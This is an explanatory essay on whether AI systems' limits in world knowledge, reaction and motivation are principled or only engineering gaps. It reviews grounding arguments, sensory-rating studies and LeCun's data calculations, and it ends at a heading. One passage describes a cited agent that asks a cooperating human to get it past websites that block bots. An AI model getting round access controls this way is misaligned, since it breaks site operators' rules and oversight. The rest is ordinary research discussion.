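# Are the Limits of AI on World Knowledge, Responsiveness and Motivation Principled, or Only Engineering Gaps?

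## What would make a limit principled rather than an engineering gap?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn mostly from text, images, sound and video that people have made and stored. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers hold that these systems have limits that people do not have. They usually argue that such a system cannot know the world as someone living in it does, respond to events as they unfold, or want anything. Defenders reply that these are mostly faults of today's products, which further work may fix.

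The dispute is about whether the limits critics have found are principled or only engineering gaps. A limit is principled if no amount of data, computing power or better design can remove it from the kind of system in question. It is an engineering gap if known kinds of work could close it, even if that took a lot of money and effort. Failing a test today doesn't show which kind of limit a system has, since it would fail in either case.

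### How developers build current systems

Most current systems are built around a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, it receives a stretch of human writing and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers treat images, audio and video in much the same way.

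After pretraining, developers show the model examples of instructions carried out well, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. These later stages used to be a modest addition to pretraining. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, they have begun over the past year to match and overtake pretraining in computing power.

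After training, the parameters freeze, and the network that the public uses stays the same from one conversation to the next, but the system around it can change a good deal. The model can write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, retrieve documents and call tools such as a web search. When developers run it in a loop of observing, acting and receiving the results, it becomes an agent. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, describe such an agent that lives on a server, keeps its memory in files it can edit, writes its own tools, and asks a cooperating human to get it past websites that block bots. Memory files partly make up for the frozen parameters because a fact saved yesterday is still in the file today.

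Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe falls short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most mental work. They list missing ingredients that include much longer working memory, continual learning (gaining lasting skill from new experience without losing the old) and sound decisions in interactive settings. They class work on these as evolution of the present approach because large research communities are already pursuing it. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture, so the consensus is mainly about engineering gaps.

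### Information, reaction and motivation

The critics' charges concern information, reaction and motivation. Information is knowledge of the world, including the parts nobody has written down. Reaction is responding to events as they happen and adapting afterwards. Motivation is having goals and acting on them. A harbour pilot uses all three when she brings in a ship. She knows the shoals, corrects for a gust, and wants the ship to arrive undamaged. The three can also exist separately. A printed chart contains information but does nothing, and a thermostat reacts to temperature with almost no information about the world.

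Motivation is the most contested of the three, partly because some writers require more for it than others. Ma and Narayanan count whatever sets goals and measures progress towards them as motivation, so an algorithm that cares about nothing could have it. Other writers require that something be at stake for the system itself, as survival is for an animal.

### Five things that "cannot" may mean

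Some limits come from computation itself. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This holds for every digital computer, however fast it is or however much memory it has. Most hard problems are less severe. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is one of the NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues remark that adding computing power is famously ineffective against these problems. People still solve them with rules of thumb and approximations. A limit of computation often rules out solving every case exactly but still allows good answers to most of the cases that come up.

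A different obstacle lies in what the data determine. Suppose a learner weighs two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, against data D. Bayes' rule gives

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

If both hypotheses make the data equally probable, the middle fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how much data of that kind arrives or how clever the learner is. The economist Herrmann-Pillath gives an example in *The limits of knowledge in AI*. His wife is a researcher named Caspary. His passport also gives his surname as Caspary, but he publishes under his earlier name. When he asked a chatbot about the two of them, it correctly described their joint research and added that it knew of no personal relationship. The public record fitted a married couple about as well as a pair of colleagues. The limit was strict for a learner confined to that record, until he published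 the essay and made the marriage part of it.

One training method may also lack something that another supplies. Ma and Narayanan argue that a purely predictive model learns which symbols tend to follow which, and that this doesn't rank any state of affairs above another, so more prediction would never produce a goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does provide a ranking, because people compare the model's answers and the training favours those they prefer. If the argument is right, developers got past the limit by adding a training stage, and enlarging the predictive stage would not have helped.

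Other limits follow from how a writer defines a term. Herrmann-Pillath writes that AI cannot reach human forms of intelligence without a human body. If having such a body is part of what makes a form of intelligence human, the claim is true by definition. A definition can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as motivation, prediction, a grasp of causality and learning from experience, set feeling and consciousness aside as human extras, and conclude that no body is needed. They concede that other definitions could lead to different conclusions. Both sides have further arguments, but no experiment will settle the part of their disagreement that comes from definitions.

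The remaining limits come from cost and hardware. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) doubts that enlarging language models alone will produce AGI, partly because they need so much data, computing power and energy. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text may run out later this decade. Such constraints can determine what gets built, but they change over time. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The trend may well break before then, but even a much slower decline would make many things that are impossible today feasible, though expensive.

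Of these five, only cost is plainly an engineering gap. A proved limit of computation applies to every digital computer. The other three are strict limits as long as the data, the training method or the definition stays fixed, but each of these can change.

### Which systems a claim covers

The scope of a claim is the set of systems it covers, such as text-only models, all models that learn from recordings, or all digital computers. For example, the claim that an AI system cannot know who won yesterday's election is true of a language model whose parameters were frozen last spring. The claim becomes false if the same network can search the web, even though nothing inside the network has changed.

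In its presidential panel report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) draws a boundary of this sort for embodied AI, meaning systems with a body that senses and acts. According to the chapter on embodied AI, an agent that only watches the world through text or video cannot learn how to make decisions and act in it. The chapter also finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied agents that perform at human level or beyond. These claims are compatible because the limit applies only to passive learners, and embodied agents can act. The chapter adds that a body is sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning and testing causes, which leaves room for agents that act only in software.

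*Position* (2026), which presents agents as a route to AGI, makes a similar argument. It grants that enlarging a single model brings shrinking gains, and concludes that researchers should pay more attention to systems of agents.

Herrmann-Pillath's essay shows how easily scope slips. Its title has it that AI can *never* achieve human intelligence, while its opening restricts the argument to current approaches, language models in particular. The four reasons that follow differ in reach:

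- Much knowledge is not available in digital form. This affects systems that learn from public data, and he himself suggests that China, with freer access to data, might do better. By his own account, then, more data would help.
- Researchers seldom publish their failures, so the record shows results without the errors that led to them. Laboratories could in principle record those too.
- Much skill is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words, like the coordination between a classical guitarist's hands. He extends this to robots.
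- Human thinking depends on a living body, down to its hormones. If true, this would count against any machine without one.

Evidence for the first reason, such as the chatbot's ignorance of his marriage, lends no support to the fourth.

### Three senses of "human-like"

A system may be like a person in what it achieves, in how it works inside, or in what it experiences, if anything. Chess programs play at least as well as any grandmaster, but they do it by searching far more positions than a person could consider. Similar results therefore do not require similar workings, and neither similar results nor similar workings would show that the program experiences the game.

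Arguments about limits often start with one sense of "limit" and end with another. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* reports the view that brains form compact abstractions where language models store a vast collection of special cases. This claim about inner workings bears on performance only with a further premise, for instance that stored cases don't cover truly new problems, which experimenters can test. Herrmann-Pillath holds that AI merely simulates human activity using a completely different system, and that simulation will always lag behind the real thing. The first claim may be true even if the second is false, as in chess, where programs work differently from human players and beat them. Whether AI has experience similar to ours is harder to investigate, because a system that learned from human descriptions of feeling can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels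 anything.

### How researchers divide

The most quoted figure comes from the AAAI panel's survey, in which 76% of respondents rated "scaling up current AI approaches" as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. News coverage changed the scope of the question. TechSpot described it as being about adding computing power and data to current AI models, while Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it as being about large language models. Fortune (2025) reported the result alongside the view of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that enlarging language models will not lead to human-level AI.

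The AAAI survey had 475 respondents. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so we can't assume that the 76% represents 361 of the 475. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodiment. Of the embodiment group, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research.

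More importantly, the survey measured doubt about one route to AGI without measuring how many respondents believe in a principled limit. Someone who thinks AGI needs continual learning, and expects to see it in five years, would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who thinks no digital computer could ever suffice. The Decoder's summary of the panel's findings lists weak long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory of past episodes, all of which researchers are trying to fix.

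The surveys and interviews of 2026 do not ask that either:

| Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) | 25 AI researchers, in interviews | They agreed that agents will improve at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development; beyond the point where agents develop AI autonomously, their predictions diverged |
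| Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* | 350 foreign-policy experts | 46% expect the most advanced AI to stay in few hands by 2035; 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and other actors |

Brandt and Segal suspect that their split reflects disagreement about whether growth in size, data and computing power will keep producing gains, but this is their interpretation, and the question was about something else.

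Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report whose text language models largely drafted under human direction, say that whether scaling is enough is arguably the central disagreement in the field. One camp sees no principled reason for the trend to fail at any particular size. The other ranges from researchers who expect a few targeted inventions to close the gap to critics who think the systems lack causal reasoning or understanding altogether. The researchers who expect such inventions are also describing an engineering gap. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the large survey of AI authors that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

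Researchers even misjudge what their colleagues believe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed specialists in language processing and found them split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language. The specialists also greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems.

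### Why failed predictions say little about the next one

Defenders of current methods often answer a claimed limit by listing earlier ones that were overcome. Models were once poor at adding large numbers, for example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts that they improved sharply when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Anyone who had inferred a lasting inability from the earlier scores would have mistaken a limit of one way of using the models for a limit of the models themselves. The example is a reason to distrust inferences from failed tests, but it has no bearing on Turing's proof or on facts that nobody recorded.

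The list is also a biased sample, because people can demonstrate a system that breaks a claimed limit, but a limit that holds produces no event to report. Some of the failed claims were also partly right. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that written rules would never capture expert intuition, and the systems his critics now point to do not run on written rules. Optimists have been wrong too, and AAAI recalls several "winters" that followed over-promising. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this record because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate new ones.

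A better argument from history is that new methods could now be scaled up faster. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. The computing power now exists, so a new method invented in 2030 could quickly get enough of it to train models the size of a human brain. If so, a limit specific to one training method may not last long after someone finds a replacement, though the argument doesn't show when that will happen.

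Even recent progress is hard to interpret. Genewein and colleagues' list of 2026 achievements includes OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. These results count against any suggestion that AI had stalled in 2025. But they do not show that the AAAI majority was wrong about scaling, because developers had meanwhile changed how they trained their models as well as the models' size.

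## How much of the world can be learned from text alone?

The charge about information is easiest to examine in a system that has learned only from text. It has processed thousands of sentences about sour lemons and slippery ice, but it has never tasted a lemon or slipped on anything. Some critics conclude that its words have no meaning, and others that its knowledge must have many gaps. The dispute over meaning is mostly philosophical, but researchers can look for the gaps by measuring how much of what people learn through their senses and bodies also appears in their writing.

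### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

Someone who knew no language could not learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, because each definition would lead only to more characters they didn't understand. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem, building on John Searle's Chinese room, an earlier thought experiment about programs and understanding. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes the problem as how an AI system's states and outputs could mean something in themselves, whether or not a person interprets them.

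Harnad thought the problem could be solved by combining symbols with neural networks that learn from sensory input. According to *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), he wanted two kinds of non-symbolic representation, one that preserves how a thing looks or sounds and one that picks out the features all members of a category share. Not every word needs its own connection to the senses, because someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". For him, the limit applied to purely symbolic systems, and a better design could remove it.

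### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied a similar worry to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and has nothing useful to offer.

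The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. The training data of a pure language model contain only form.
3. A learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.
4. So a system that trains only on form has no way to learn meaning.

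Bender and Koller present this as an a priori conclusion, which would make it a principled limit. But its scope is narrow, because premise 2 would not cover a system that also received photographs with its captions.

Premise 3 is the doubtful one, although it holds in some cases. Suppose there were a mirror image of our world, whose inhabitants used "left" for what we call the right side and "right" for what we call the left. They would write the same books as we do, so a learner with only the books could never tell which side "left" names. But the same learner could work out that pianists usually play the low notes with the left hand, that most people write badly with their left hand, and that someone who makes four quarter turns to the left ends up facing the same way as before. It would have learned a great deal from the text about how left and right fit into the world, and would lack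 one fact. Premise 3 supports the conclusion only if meaning consists entirely of what text leaves open.

The story also suggests that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, as Bender and Koller expected. But the octopus is a poor stand-in for a language model here. It had overheard two people, whereas GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on text that would take a person about 20,000 years to read. That text covers bears, sticks and self-defence. The octopus may have failed because it had too little text rather than because it had only text.

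### A thinker without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2024) restates the grounding objection as the argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He rejects the claim that thought requires senses, using the example of a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might begin with arithmetic, judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

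We can conceive of a being that thinks without senses, and do so without contradiction. Chalmers takes this as good reason to think such a being is possible, unless something defeats the inference, such as a discovery that all thinking has a hidden essence tied to the senses. He considers several possible defeaters and finds each plausible for some thought but much less plausible for all of it. Some concepts plausibly depend on sensory experience, for example, but it is hard to see how the concept "two" does. He finds the same problem with theories that tie thought to the body, to action or to the environment. Chalmers admits that these quick arguments are far from conclusive, and readers who distrust inferences from what is conceivable to what is possible will want more. Still, anyone who insists that all thought requires senses or a body has to explain why a proof about primes would require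 them.

A language model is closer to what Chalmers calls a thinker/talker, which takes in and produces language but has no other senses. Language would let it think about far more than a pure thinker could. From sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii" it could learn to think about Obama, much as people think about someone they know only from newspapers. The name reached it through a chain of speakers that began with Obama himself. On this view, text is causally connected to the world through the people who wrote it.

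Chalmers concedes that a thinker without senses could not fully grasp concepts such as red, painful and loud. It would arguably also lack a full grasp of walking or dancing, and of space as we perceive it, although it could understand its geometry. It would not know how to ride a bicycle. Its grasp of red would resemble that of Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who learns every physical fact about colour while living in a black and white room.

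This concession may make little difference to performance. Chalmers suggests that if Mary were an ideal reasoner, it isn't clear that seeing red for the first time would let her answer any new questions. Before then, she lacked the experience of red and the concept that goes with it, but a written exam might never reveal this. He concludes that a lack of senses would not by itself prevent a language model from thinking, though he does not claim that present models think.

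### How words preserve the arrangement of colours

Colour is hard to learn about without eyes because no other sense detects it, but text still contains a good deal of information about it. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to words that people use in similar sentences. People write about sunsets, flames and autumn leaves using both "red" and "orange", while the uses of "orange" and "blue" overlap less, partly because of how the colours look. The model can therefore place "orange" nearer to "red" than to "blue" even if no sentence in its training data states that red and orange look alike.

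Researchers can test this by comparing distances. Ten colours, for example, make 45 pairs. For each pair, researchers measure how far apart the two colours are in the model and how different they look to people, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances. A high correlation means the colours have roughly the same arrangement in the model as in human vision. Psychologists call this method representational similarity analysis. It compares only relations, so it can find a match even though a model's numbers and a person's sensations have nothing else in common.

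In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found a match between human colour perception and the arrangement of colour words in language models that are tiny by current standards. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick showed that text-only models could generalise spatial directions such as left and right. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) cites both results.

The same thing happens with ordinary objects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave a text-trained model, LLaMA3-70B, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded its internal state as it named the thing described. They then used the distances between these states to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing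 and 43% for an older technique that assigns each word a single fixed list of numbers. No method could reach 100%, because people don't always agree about the odd one out. A model that had only processed text could therefore predict a good part of the choices people made by looking at pictures.

### What people born blind know about appearance

People who have been blind since birth also have to learn about colour without seeing it. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) reviews decades of work in which blind people acquire and use most concepts much as sighted people do. Colour is a partial exception. In a 2021 study by Saysani and colleagues, blind participants sorted most things into categories as sighted participants did but varied much more in how they grouped colours. Connolly and colleagues found in 2007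 that colour influenced which fruits and vegetables sighted people considered similar, but not which ones blind people did.

Two studies from Marina Bedny's laboratory suggest how blind people learn about the appearance of things they cannot see. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults about the size, shape, skin texture and colour of animals. The groups agreed fairly well on everything except colour. This would be surprising if blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, because sighted people find colour the easiest feature to describe. The blind participants seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Kim and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to name yellow as the colour of a banana. But both groups reasoned about colour in similar ways. For instance, they expected two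 bananas to match in colour more often than two cars.

A blind person who has heard relatively little about the colour of bananas can still understand what colours depend on. A language model is in almost the reverse position, since its training data contain many mentions of yellow bananas. The comparison is limited, because blind people can touch, peel and eat a banana. Their case shows that a rich understanding of visible things doesn't require vision, but not that language alone would be enough.

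Blindness may affect which knowledge comes to mind more than what people know. Toro-Hernández and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 22 blind and 26 sighted Italians describing what words mean, with a minute for each word. Sighted speakers moved less predictably from one property to the next when the word was abstract, such as "jealousy", than when it was concrete. Blind speakers showed no such difference and were unusually unpredictable for some concrete words with a distinctive look, such as "penguin". An earlier analysis of the same recordings found that blind speakers mentioned no fewer properties overall, but fewer perceptual ones and more about context.

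### Where language models differ most from people

The most detailed comparison of human and machine concepts is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The study used about 4,442 English words that appear in two large collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine their meanings are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each concept through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body.

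The team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM and Gemini from Google. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. At first the models replied that they had no body and could not experience anything by touch, so the researchers changed the question to how much *human beings* experience the concept that way. Each model completed the ratings four times.

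For most of the qualities outside the senses and movement, the models' ratings correlated with the human averages at above 0.5, where 1 would mean that they put the words in exactly the same order. Correlations for the senses and for movement were significantly lower. But people also disagree with one another, so the researchers added a fairer test. They checked whether a model agreed with an individual person any less than two people agreed with each other, and repeated this for every model and every quality:

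| Kind of quality | Example | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less than a person would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | How exciting is "flower"? | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | How much do people experience it by smelling? | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | How much do people experience it by moving the torso? | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the sensory and motor rows.

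The decline is less regular than it looks in the table. When Xu, Peng and colleagues compared the arrangement of words, as in the colour example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did only slightly worse on the senses than on non-sensory qualities, but much worse on movement. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and movement. GPT-4 also did not always do worse on bodily qualities. Its correlation with the human averages was 0.93 for pleasantness, but 0.76 for touch and 0.64 for excitement.

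GPT-4's training on images may explain its lead over GPT-3.5, which was largest for the qualities most closely tied to sight, but the two models also differ in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later model that handles only text, and it did about as well as GPT-4, so training on images can't be the only way to reach that level.

The study's main models are old. Its GPT ratings date from May and June 2023, and no system on sale today is much like GPT-3.5. The study suggests that the results on movement are poor either because people seldom describe movements in writing or because concepts of action depend on having a body. The first would be a shortage of data, and the second might be something that no amount of text could repair. Even so, the study accepts that language alone might supply knowledge of the other senses "in the limit", but describes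 learning it this way as very inefficient, which would make the shortfall an engineering gap.

### Why some of the missing knowledge was there already

If a model gives poor ratings because it lacks the relevant information, changing how people question it should not help, and training it on some words should do little to improve its ratings of others. Three later studies can be used to check these predictions.

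In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, extra training on human ratings of 2,358 words, then tested it on 1,572 others. The model's arrangement of the test words by sensory and motor qualities became much closer to the human one, with the correlation rising from 0.192 before the training to 0.724 after it.

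The extra ratings came from people with bodies, so the training did add information. But a person's rating of "pedal" contains nothing specific about "whisper", so to rate new words well, the model had to use what it had already learned about them. Before the extra training, the model's ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight correlated with people's own ratings at −0.08, no better than random answers. GPT-4o-mini accepts images and can describe what a sunset looks like, so it probably already had information about which things people see but was not connecting it to a question about ratings.

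Training on Dutch words rated for the senses but not for movement also raised the English score, to 0.577, and the separate movement score, from 0.105 to 0.345. However, training the model on multiple-choice questions about perception hardly improved its ratings, and five of the eleven qualities showed no improvement. Training on ratings had taught the model one kind of task, using knowledge it mostly already had, and there is little sign that it gained a new general understanding of bodily experience.

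Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a large difference between what models produce unprompted and what they produce when asked directly. They repeated two psychological experiments on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In the first, they asked each model to list four properties or situations that came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", then sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, inner states and emotions, social content, and word association. Compared with people, the models gave more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states.

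For each category, the researchers calculated whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the second experiment, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better than small ones. The human figures are based on group averages, so a single person would also fall short of them, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

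When the researchers asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, such as emotion, colour and movement, the best model scored 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better. In two small Gemma models from Google, the researchers also found internal features that rose and fell with human ratings of most of these qualities. Strengthening the feature for social content made one of the models list more social properties.

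Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that more text and larger models will probably not close the gap in free listing, and that developers may have to change how they design and train models. They may be right about the listing task. But the rating results make ignorance of emotion an unlikely cause, since a model that rates the emotional content of "justice" well evidently has some information about it. People who list properties report what occurs to them, and, as the researchers point out, nobody trained the models to list the same things. Like the blind Italians, the models differ from sighted people in what they list first. This difference in how they work could matter for a system that writes advice or stories without further instruction.

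Sensory prompting, the technique that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025, offers the cleanest evidence because it adds no training at all. They gave captions to text-only models from the Qwen3 family and asked them to continue writing, sometimes with an instruction to imagine *seeing* the scene and sometimes to imagine *hearing* it. They then compared the language model's internal states with those of a vision model that had learned only from images and had received the pictures themselves. For each caption *i* they found its *k* nearest neighbours in the language model, N(i), and the neighbours of the matching picture in the vision model, N′(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

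Align = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

If each caption shared three of its ten nearest neighbours with its picture, the score would be 0.3.

The cue to see raised the match with the vision model and lowered the match with a model trained on sounds, while the cue to hear did the opposite. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a fried rice dish, the language model without a cue wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, the model described rice, omelette and toppings, and the neighbours were other plates of food. Adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse, so the improvement depended on details that fit the scene. The match improved only when the model wrote a continuation, and it improved more in bigger models.

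The practical gain was small. The model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures using only captions, and an instruction to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1. The parameters were the same with and without the instruction, so the better match must have come from information already in the model or the caption.

### What text leaves out

In a 2022 interview, Yann LeCun gave an example of knowledge that he thought no text contained. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. Everyone knows this, so nobody writes it down, and LeCun predicted that even a far larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text. In an essay that year, which Chalmers quotes, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning called the common sense of language models "skin deep".

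Chatbots were answering the question correctly within about a year. The evidence is informal and comes from people who typed the question in and posted the reply. Later models are weaker evidence, because LeCun's example and its answer are now all over the web and many of these models also trained on images. Still, the prediction failed. People may not write that objects move with tables, but they do write about trays, carts, spilled coffee and tablecloth tricks, and a model can infer the general rule from these even if no single sentence states it.

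Some information is missing from text altogether. Text cannot settle which side "left" names, although a single labeled picture could. If Chalmers is right, no amount of text can supply the full concept of red either, whether or not that gap ever causes the system to answer incorrectly. A system also cannot learn from text any facts that nobody recorded and that don't follow from anything recorded.

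Movement is the hardest case to classify. The ratings evidence suggests that much of the gap Xu, Peng and colleagues measured arose because models failed to use available information, which further training or a better question can correct. But a 0-to-5 rating of how much "pedalling" involves the legs is a very coarse summary of pedalling. A model could get every such rating right and still lack what a cyclist knows about how far to lean into a bend on a wet road.

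## Do images and video supply what text leaves out?

A film of a cyclist can show how far she leans into a bend, so pictures supply some of what text omits. Yann LeCun, whose prediction about the table failed, still thinks that no system will reach human-level intelligence by learning from text alone, and that AI has to learn about the world partly by watching it. He has a commercial stake in being right, because he has left Meta to build such systems at a new company, AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMI has raised about $1 billion.

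### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's best-known argument is a calculation. In the version that 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported for a Chinese news site, a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is nearly all the public text on the internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. At the upper end of the range for text, this gives:

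Text: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So a small child has received about as much data through the eyes as the model has from all that text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

His figure for vision is plausible. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 10 million bits a second for one human retina, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. But in an earlier interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he assumed 20 megabytes a second and only 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which put the child ahead by a factor of about fifty. That lead has since vanished and his conclusion has stayed the same, so the conclusion can't depend on the child having seen more. The remaining argument is that text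 is running short, while YouTube users upload 10¹⁴ bytes of video about every 30 minutes, by LeCun's estimate in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner can gain. A camera pointed at an empty corridor all day fills a disk with video but gives a learner almost nothing. Text is closer to a summary, because the writer has already chosen what to mention. Xie and Alanwar cite a system that rebuilds realistic images from a caption and a little extra data, using 0.003 bits per pixel. At that rate, a million-pixel picture needs fewer than 400 bytes, though the rebuilt picture won't match the original in every detail.

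In *Model Distillation*, Le (2025) records LeCun's answer to the complaint about redundancy. Many systems learn by predicting one part of the data from another, which works only if the parts contain overlapping information. If no frame of a film helped predict the next, there would be nothing to learn. LeCun is right that redundancy can help, but this makes the number of bytes an even worse guide to how much a system will learn.

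People born blind are a harder case for the calculation. Xie and Alanwar collect older estimates that put the data rate of touch at about a tenth that of vision, and the rate of hearing at about a hundredth. On those figures, a blind child takes in roughly a ninth as much data as a sighted child takes in through the eyes alone, and still grows up with human intelligence. So huge amounts of sensory data can't be necessary, although a blind child can still touch and handle things. The same review estimates that people take in 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20, which is at least a thousand times less than a large model. Children clearly learn language more efficiently, which may be due to their senses or to the structure of the brain they are born with.

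Even if the argument worked perfectly, it would count only against systems that learn from text alone. Many of today's systems also learn from images, and LeCun himself plans to train on video, which is digital data too.

### LeCun's other objections to language models

LeCun also argues that language models make too many mistakes over long stretches of text. Lokad, a software company, sets out the reasoning on its blog. If each token has a probability *p* of being wrong, the probability that *n* tokens are all right is

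(1 − p)ⁿ.

With one error per thousand tokens, a model would get through 1,000 tokens without a mistake 37% of the time, and through 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and never repaired, so it fits a model that writes its answer straight through without checking. A model can also notice a mistake and go back, and an agent that writes a program can run it and fix what breaks. The agents that translated the 500,000-line program could not have done so without correcting their errors.

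A third objection is that an agent must be able to predict what its actions will bring about, which LeCun says language models cannot do. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, develop this formally. Where a language model learns to predict the next token, a world model learns a function

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),

where *s* is the state of the world and *a* is an action. Different states can produce the same text, so more text may never settle which one is true. The same limit applies to video, since a full suitcase and an empty one can look identical until someone lifts them.

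Their experiment used a game with rules written in ordinary English. Agents trained on a simulator of the game won about 79% of the time, while language models working from text descriptions won 11%. The comparison is lopsided because the trained agents had the exact state of the game and had practised. The result is also odd evidence that text is inadequate, since the researchers built the simulator from the written rules. It does suggest that a system plays a long game better if it keeps an explicit record of where everything is.

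### Predicting meaning instead of pixels

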